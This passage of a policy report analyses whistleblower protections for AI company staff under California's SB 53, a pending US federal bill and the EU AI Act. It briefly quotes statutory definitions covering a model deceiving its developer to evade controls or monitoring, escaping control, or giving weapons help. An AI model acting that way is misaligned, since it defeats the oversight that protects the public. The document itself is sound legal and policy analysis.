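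A company's conduct can also contradict its written policy. Meta has a decent score, but it is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, who wrote a critical memoir. Under an emergency arbitration order, she may not promote the book and faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

### What existing law adds

Internal policies do not usually give employees rights they can enforce in court. AIWI notes that employers' standard at-will terms tend to preserve management's full discretion. The companies' position therefore relies on statutes to protect employees when the internal channel fails.

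Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes that her company is about to release a model whose safeguards against misuse do not work. Her best protection is California Labor Code section 1102.5, which forbids retaliation against public and private employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It also forbids company rules that prevent such reports. But it does not help her unless the release would break a law, however bad the safeguards are.

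California's SB 53 narrowed this gap in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so reporting that a developer has broken its framework now means reporting a violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The law also requires these developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting process.

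Two federal statutes protect people who report financial wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of public companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to two whistleblower lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). If the engineer worked for Google or Meta and her employer had assured investors that the safeguards worked, she could argue that her report qualified. At a private company, she would normally have no claim under the Act, even if the model were dangerous.

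The Dodd-Frank Act lets people who report securities violations to the SEC sue over retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover someone who has reported only inside the company. This is a problem for the companies' position, because an employee who follows their advice and starts with a manager does not yet have that protection.

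AIWI reports that 75% of the people who won SEC awards in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in SEC-documented retaliation cases. Retaliation is therefore mostly a problem for people who used the route the companies recommend. This does not prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, since most people start there and an employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by Stephen Kohn, the lawyer in the OpenAI complaint, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest.

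SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so OpenAI's whistleblowers could complain to the SEC in 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported that they also alleged the company's agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower awards. The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so it would not help the engineer describe faulty safeguards to a public health agency.

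The engineer also faces a separate risk over trade secrets, because she may have to reveal some to explain what is wrong. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This partly addresses the companies' worry about secrecy, since an employee can inform the authorities without informing competitors. But the immunity again requires a suspected violation, does not cover disclosures to journalists, and does not stop the company from dismissing her.

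She would have more protection in New York. Since 2022, section 740 of the state's labor law has protected employees, former employees and contractors who report an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but not if the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the order that the companies recommend, but it comes with legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among the states, but Bullock and Arnold cite a similar rule in Illinois. Neither state's law does much for staff in California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, and neither protects someone who goes straight to the press.

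### The dismissal of January 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to TechSpot, she had opposed the "adult mode" that Sam Altman announced in October 2025, which would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety. In a Wall Street Journal story that The Currency carried, she called the company's stated reason, sexual discrimination against a male colleague, "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had "made valuable contributions" and that her objections had played no part in the decision.

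If her account is right, she did what the companies ask of their staff by objecting internally, early and to people who could change the decision. She was also senior enough to be heard. Existing law would probably still have given her little protection. A product that offers sexual content to adults breaks no obvious law, so a claim under section 1102.5 would depend on whether she reasonably believed that the launch would break one, perhaps a law on protecting children. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, which weakens any claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the press accounts mention no report to the SEC that could support a claim under Dodd-Frank. If she could first show that she had made a protected report and that it contributed to her dismissal, section 1102.6 of the Labor Code would hold OpenAI to a demanding standard, requiring it to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it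 would have dismissed her anyway.

If the company's account is right, OpenAI had a duty to deal with the discrimination, whatever the executive thought of its products, and objecting to a launch should not make anyone impossible to dismiss. But OpenAI was judging a complaint against someone who had criticized it.

OpenAI's new policy, dated 12 January 2026, around the time of the dismissal, would not have solved this problem. The same internal teams investigate discrimination and retaliation. The investigator discusses the findings with HR, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may check on the person who reported retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case, but the policy does not provide for an outside investigator to examine both complaints and publish a finding, which would have helped whichever side was telling the truth.

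## The case for AI-specific protection in US law

In most of the United States, an engineer can lose her job for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Supporters of AI-specific statutes want to close that gap and address the industry's own ways of keeping staff quiet, such as threats to employees' equity. Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower law works best when legislators fit it to an industry, and that Congress usually does so too late. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron accounting scandal and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis.

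California's whistleblower rules for AI staff, part of SB 53, have been in force since January 2026. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover far more people and dangers, but it has not passed.

Legislators writing a whistleblower law for one industry have to define the industry, its insiders and its dangers, and each definition leaves somebody out. New York's general whistleblower law mostly avoids this problem because it protects staff in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger.

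### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Other companies may have passed the threshold without announcing it, so their staff cannot be sure the law covers them.

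Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects every employee of a frontier developer in the state who reports a breach of SB 53. By creating new duties for companies, SB 53 expanded what they can report. An employee may now report, for example, that a large developer has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or that a developer has failed to tell the state about a serious incident on time. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees previously had no protected way to correct a company's claims about its safety framework, though they may correct them only to the authorities.

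A smaller group may also report a danger that breaks no rule. The law calls its members covered employees, and section 1107, in the text published by FindLaw, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and death, injury or damage to property follows.
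- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that a concern should not have to end in such dramatic events before someone may report it. But the list describes the employee's job, not the content of her report, so someone who works to prevent the theft of model weights is a covered employee even if no one has ever tried to steal them.

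It is harder to say whose jobs qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety. Read broadly, it could include anyone involved in information security, since stolen weights are on the list. Read narrowly, it could cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. Until one does, an employee near the edge of the definition can find out whether she is protected only by making a report and being punished for it.

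Neither rule protects contractors. According to Luskin, the definition also excludes consultants, outside auditors and company employees whose work does not touch critical safety incidents, although those employees can still report a breach of the law under section 1102.5. Excluding contractors matters more at AI companies than at many others because AI companies often hire outsiders for safety tests and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. For example, a red-teamer on a six-month contract might discover that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. She may know more about the danger than any employee, but SB 53 does not stop the company from ending her contract because she reported it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is really an employee.

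Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to California's AI bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

### What covered employees may report, and to whom

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

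A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. Critics consider these thresholds for casualties and damage too high for risks that are so hard to calculate.

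The listed kinds exclude some serious dangers. If a criminal directed a model to attack a bank's computers, the attack would fall outside the definition however much damage it did, because a human was in charge. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity, harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, and harm in which the model played no material part.

Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Luskin thinks it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the California or the US Attorney General, but this probably matters little, since the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. Reports to Congress are in more doubt, because the law does not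 define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI question whether the term includes members of Congress. An employee who wrote to her senator might therefore not be protected.

The state's Office of Emergency Services is missing from the list, although developers have to send it their own incident reports. Any employee can still report a breach of the law to the office, because section 1102.5 protects reports to any government agency. But a covered employee who wants to warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of the law has to choose between the Attorney General and a federal authority. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and no federal body has clear responsibility for such risks.

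The section does not protect anyone who goes to the press. It prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to these recipients, and contracts that prevent reports under section 1102.5. A company can no longer use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. The section does not forbid non-disparagement agreements that cover public statements, so the agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 would still be largely lawful.

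### What companies must provide

Every frontier developer must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. The law names two ways to do this. The company can either keep a notice displayed in each workplace and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure that each one acknowledges the notice. An employee who receives the yearly letter would also know that the company regards her as covered.

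Large frontier developers must give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses.

These rules improve on some of the companies' own policies. OpenAI sets no deadline for its review of AI safety concerns, but a covered employee who uses the statutory process must receive a monthly update. Reports must also reach the board, so a compliance team cannot withhold them. However, if an employee accuses one founder, the company may still share her report with the other founders.

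An employee can use the anonymous reporting process if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Suppose a covered employee sincerely reports that a model can evade its monitoring, but she has misread a log file that any careful colleague would have understood. If the company learns her name and demotes her, section 1107.1 gives her no claim, even though she used the process properly. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if they open the process only to covered employees, and the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The law also does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the authorities, although the Attorney General must omit from published reports anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

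### Retaliation claims and the disputed fine

If a developer dismisses a covered employee after she reports a risk, she has to show in court only that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, as section 1102.6 already requires in other California whistleblower cases.

She can also ask a judge for an injunction while the case continues, for example to keep her in her job. She need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, and the judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, so a dispute like Ryan Beiermeister's, over whether a complaint against an executive was genuine, could reach the judge at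 this early stage.

Section 1107.1 sets no fine for retaliation, though some accounts of SB 53 give a figure of 10,000 dollars and others 1 million dollars per violation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 10,000 dollars comes from section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, and SB 53 did not raise it. The 1 million dollars is the maximum fine for each violation of a developer's other duties under SB 53. A company that concealed an incident and dismissed the employee who reported the concealment could therefore be fined up to 1 million dollars for the concealment but no more than 10,000 dollars for the dismissal.

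Even the smaller fine, 10,000 dollars under section 1102.5, may not apply in every case. An employee who reported a catastrophic risk that involved no violation of law would rely on section 1107.1 instead. That section makes its remedies cumulative with those of all other California laws, but it does not expressly extend another section's fine to new cases. Even where the fine applies, it would not deter a company with revenue of 500 million dollars.

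A lawsuit could cost the company much more, though how much is also in dispute. The Institute for Law & AI expects successful employees to receive damages under the existing Labor Code. Luskin correctly notes that the section mentions attorney's fees and injunctions but neither back pay nor damages, and she argues that employees may first have to litigate over what they can win. The section's reference to other laws, however, gives the Institute's view some support. Luskin adds that the section permits agreements to arbitrate disputes privately. She also thinks many AI employees in California would do better with an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal under the public policy exception, which does not require them to prove a catastrophic risk.

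### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The House companion bill is H.R. 3460. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, presented the Act as an answer to severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage AI staff from talking to the federal government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) from Coons's office.

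The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, with no minimum revenue or computing power. It also defines artificial intelligence broadly, to include almost any system that learns from data or does tasks that need human-like perception or planning, but it excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. A researcher at OpenAI could probably claim protection, and so could a radiographer whose hospital was using a faulty diagnostic system.

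People could report either an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak protection of model weights would fit this definition well, even if OpenAI had broken no law. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

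The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It would also protect people who testify in or help with an official investigation. Like SB 53, it would not protect disclosures to journalists. But it would remove the doubt about whether reports to Congress are protected, and it would cover internal reports, which Dodd-Frank does not.

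Beiermeister would have had a better claim under S. 1792 than under existing law. SB 53 would not have helped, since a sexual chatbot is not a catastrophic risk. Under S. 1792, she could have argued that she reasonably believed the product posed a specific danger to children and that OpenAI had not responded to it properly. She would still have had to link her objections to her dismissal.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal district court and have a jury trial. If the department decides in time, the bill does not give her the right to start over before a jury.

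The bill would give a successful employee more than section 1107.1 does, but less help while she waits.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Where a claim starts | A court or state agency | The Labor Department |
| What the employee must show | That the report contributed to the punishment | The same, under rules taken from an existing federal law |
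| Help during the case | An injunction, on reasonable cause | Nothing in the bill's own text |
| What she can win | Attorney's fees, plus whatever other state laws allow | Her job back at the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs |
| Prior agreement to arbitrate | No rule against it | Cannot stop her from making a claim |
| Fine for the company | None in this section | None |

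The rule on arbitration is part of a wider ban on waivers. No contract, policy or condition of employment could remove or change an employee's rights under the bill. A company could still ask a new engineer to sign an agreement to arbitrate every dispute, but it could not use that agreement to block her complaint under the bill.

The bill also offers no reward for reporting, as Legal 500 notes, so an AI whistleblower who wanted one would have to use another scheme, such as the SEC's programme.

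### How long an employee has to sue

Summaries of the bill differ on its time limits. Legal 500 gives six years. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, gives six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the relevant facts, "whichever is later", with an absolute limit of ten years.

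The bill contains the three figures but not the phrase "whichever is later." It bars suits filed more than six years after the violation "or" more than three years after the person suing knew, or should have known, the important facts. On a strict reading, passing either limit ends the claim. If a company dismisses an engineer in March 2027 and she knows the reason at once, she has until March 2030 on the strict reading, or until March 2033 on Gitau and colleagues' reading.

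The ten-year limit is a good reason to prefer their reading. A ban on suing after ten years would be pointless if no one could sue after six, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The sponsors probably meant the later date, but they could remove the doubt by adding three words.

These limits apply only to the lawsuit. Before suing, the engineer must complain to the Labor Department, and the bill has her use the procedure Congress wrote for aviation workers in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code. Any deadline for complaints in that procedure would also apply to her, so an engineer who knew only about the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline and lose her claim.

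### The proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues support passing the bill but propose amendments, some of which would protect people it leaves out. AI companies often allow independent organisations to test models before release, sometimes without paying them. A researcher at one of these organisations may see that the company has published only the flattering results, but she is neither its employee nor its contractor. The proposed change would protect anyone to whom a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. There is good precedent for protecting people who don't work directly for the company. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors.

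The amendment would also give foreign staff on work visas more protection. An engineer on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, may lose her right to stay in the country along with her job. The amendment would treat withdrawing sponsorship because of a report as retaliation. If she could make a credible case that retaliation had put her visa at risk, the government would let her stay and work for up to two years, and for longer while her complaint was pending. Double back pay would be of little use to someone who had already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues cite the POWER Act as a precedent, but it is only a proposed law, and adding immigration provisions to an employment bill could cost it votes.

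Another amendment would explicitly name equity in the bill's back-pay remedy. The bill doubles back pay without defining it, and courts disagree over whether unvested equity counts. In a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a court held that stock options are not wages. Excluding equity would make a large difference at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court left out equity, double back pay for one year would come to between 86 and 112% of such an engineer's normal annual pay, so the doubling would do little more than make up for the missing equity. This amendment seems to be the easiest of the proposals to justify, because it would clarify a remedy that the bill already offers and would address the threat that OpenAI made to departing staff.

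Gitau and colleagues also want a rule, like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, that would make it illegal for a company to use any agreement that discourages protected reports. Under the current text, a company could not enforce such an agreement against a whistleblower. But it could still ask staff to sign one, and people who don't know their rights might obey it.

They would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They think the phrase would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The bill reduces this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that the conduct is an AI violation. But courts would still have to decide what counts as an appropriate response, and no other federal whistleblower law has settled that question. Another change would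 extend the bill to violations of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 has no federal protection unless the breach also involves a substantial danger, a security lapse or a violation of federal law.

The proposed penalties are much harsher. The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial danger. If a company punished anyone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise, as California law already does. Fines this large would get companies' attention, but together with the presumption they could make companies afraid to discipline anyone who had recently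 made a report, even with good reason.

The last amendment would protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if she had already reported the problem and no one had taken adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The amendment would not protect disclosures of classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that US law has never allowed employees to go directly to the public in this way.

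These conditions are more precise than the fourth principle of the 2024 open letter, and the exception for imminent danger resembles one in New York's law that lets employees go to a public body before telling their employer. The condition about retaliation is much looser. Many at-will employees could reasonably expect punishment for an internal report, and they could then go to a journalist before telling anyone else. The amendment also has no exception for trade secrets or for security details that would help an attacker, so it does not address Joshua Achiam's objection to the letter.

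### Opposition and the attempts to pass the bill

According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Public opponents are much harder to find. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 describes the attempt but names no objector. The bill was still pending in November.

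A single objection can block a bill under this procedure, even if few senators oppose it. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy used the same procedure to try to pass a different bill, which would have required a way to shut down advanced AI systems. Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions.

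Paul's objection would have some force against S. 1792, whose definition of AI covers software used in hospitals, banks and shops. An employer that had never trained a model could face federal claims over software it had bought. But the bill limits only what an employer may do to a person who reports a problem, not how anyone builds or uses AI, so an employer that does not retaliate has little to do. A company might also reasonably object that any of the 535 members of Congress could receive its secrets. However, the bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, and Congress has let corporate employees report to its members under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for years.

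In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups asked Congress to pass the bill as a minimum, in addition to state protections, but warned that it would fulfil its potential only alongside "meaningful AI laws". Few federal laws govern AI, which limits the breaches of federal law that employees can report. However, the clause on substantial danger makes the bill less dependent on other laws than the coalition suggests.

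In June 2026 the bill's sponsors, Grassley and Coons, also proposed nearly identical protections in amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the military policy bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

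The House passed its version of the defence bill, but on 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats opposed the motion over military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains. By early November the Senate had not begun to debate the bill, and so had not voted on the whistleblower amendment. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the final version, mainly limits on chip exports to China.

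### Broader federal bills and the state laws

The other federal proposals matter to whistleblowers partly because they would preempt state laws, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also co-sponsored the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to 1 million dollars a day. The draft also included whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues count as progress, though with more reservations than they have about Grassley's bill. It would have preempted state laws on the development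 of AI models for three years.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither Saxena nor WLRN mentions a whistleblower clause in the FRONTIER Act, and Saxena does not say what happened to the one in the draft.

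Trahan's office told Saxena that the plan would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If federal rules replaced the duties in SB 53, employees in California could still report breaches of the federal rules, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. They would lose protection where the federal rules were weaker. Covered employees' right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule would be the most likely to be overridden. It belongs to a statute written for AI developers, whereas the draft spared state rules on how people use AI and general laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Courts might have to settle whether a rule about employees' reports counts as a rule about developing models.

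Federal preemption of state AI laws would take less whistleblower protection from staff in New York and Illinois. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gitau and colleagues say employees should be able to report breaches of it under federal law, but they don't present it as a source of whistleblower protection. General laws in both states already protect staff who report dangers, even when no rule has been broken. A preemption clause aimed at AI laws would probably leave these general laws in place, so a general statute may protect AI staff more durably than one written for them.

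Preemption in its original form has since become less likely. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a separate measure that would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

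At the start of December 2026, AI staff still had no federal whistleblower law specific to them. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Grassley and his co-sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could help a bill with three Democratic senators among its original sponsors. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump's signature. In September Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggests that he would not sign new rules for AI. But he was responding to calls to restrain the companies' work, and he might respond differently to a bill that only protects their employees.

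## The European Union's approach

The European Union (EU) extended its existing general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to cover AI. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

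The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. The Whistleblower Directive instead sets requirements that each member state must write into its own law. An AI engineer in Paris therefore gets most of her whistleblower rights from the French law that implements the directive, and a colleague in Berlin gets most of his from the German one.

### Why protection began in August 2026

The AI Act took effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other products, since August 2025. Article 87 has no start date of its own, so it took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. Employees who reported a breach of the bans in the year and a half before then could not rely on Article 87.

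Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the European Commission's warning that staff who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had, for the time being, no legal protection against retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) took a more hopeful view, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the EU's whistleblower directive has always covered product safety. That argument still matters to anyone whose employer punished them for a report made before August 2026.

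The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's general application date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It amends no article between Articles 77 and 95, so whistleblower protection is unchanged. The general application date also stayed the same.

But the Omnibus did change which breaches staff can report. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An engineer who finds that her company's sorting software lacks proper human oversight cannot yet report this as a breach of those requirements, although it may break another law, such as the one on data protection. The Omnibus also banned AI systems made to generate sexual images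 of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Staff can report breaches of this ban from 2 December 2026, when it takes effect.

### How the directive protects people

The directive covers nearly everyone who learns of a breach through work. It would protect a red-teamer on a six-month contract who reported a breach, whereas SB 53 does not cover her. The directive also protects facilitators, who help a whistleblower to report. In their guide to the directive and the AI Act, Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and AIWI respectively, note that only individuals count as facilitators, so a colleague who helps to prepare a report is protected but a charity is not.

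Organisations with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, put an impartial person or department in charge of it, and meet the directive's deadlines. OpenAI sets itself no deadline for reviewing AI safety concerns, but any of its European subsidiaries large enough to need a channel would have to give feedback within three months if the concern involved a breach of EU law.

Staff may also report directly to an authority, or to the company and an authority at the same time. Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, the directive also protects people who report only inside the company.

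Unlike SB 53 and the bill in Congress, the directive also protects public disclosure under certain conditions. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would put her at risk of retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, perhaps because officials are colluding with the company.

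The first condition in Article 15 of the European Union's directive requires that the authority, as well as the employer, has failed to act. Koivula and Koch suggest instead that an unanswered internal report is enough. Under the directive, an engineer whose managers ignore her report for three months should therefore go to the authority before she calls a journalist. The rule on retaliation is narrower than the one Gitau and colleagues propose for the United States, because fear of retaliation by the employer does not by itself justify skipping the authority.

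Under the directive, if a whistleblower suffers harm at work after making a report, the court must presume that the employer retaliated. The employer then has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds", according to a primer on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. In California, a covered employee usually has to show first that her report contributed to the punishment. Had the directive applied to Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal, OpenAI would have had to justify it from the start, provided that she could show that her objections concerned a breach of EU law. If an employer cannot justify its action, the employee can get her job back with full back pay, and some countries add further damages.

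The directive also weakens confidentiality agreements. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, a whistleblower is not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure, including one that protects trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. Article 24 prevents employers from using contracts, including private arbitration agreements, to take these rights away.

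The largest exclusion is national security, which remains the responsibility of member states. The directive does not generally cover breaches of the rules on buying defence and security equipment, and it does not override the protection of classified information or lawyer-client confidentiality. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who thinks her company's targeting software for an army is unsafe would therefore have no breach of the Act to report.

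### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

On 24 November 2025 the Commission opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, an external reporting channel for AI staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, runs it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that reports go directly to this office rather than to a national authority.

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They may be current or former employees, freelancers, shareholders or board members. The Omnibus widened this group by giving the office sole charge of most AI systems that companies build on their own models, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

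The Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool lets people report in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. It gives each whistleblower an encrypted inbox for following the report's progress and answering the office's questions anonymously. Investigators often cannot ask anonymous whistleblowers for missing information, and the inbox helps with this. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within 14 whether the case falls within its powers. It follows the directive's time limits for feedback.

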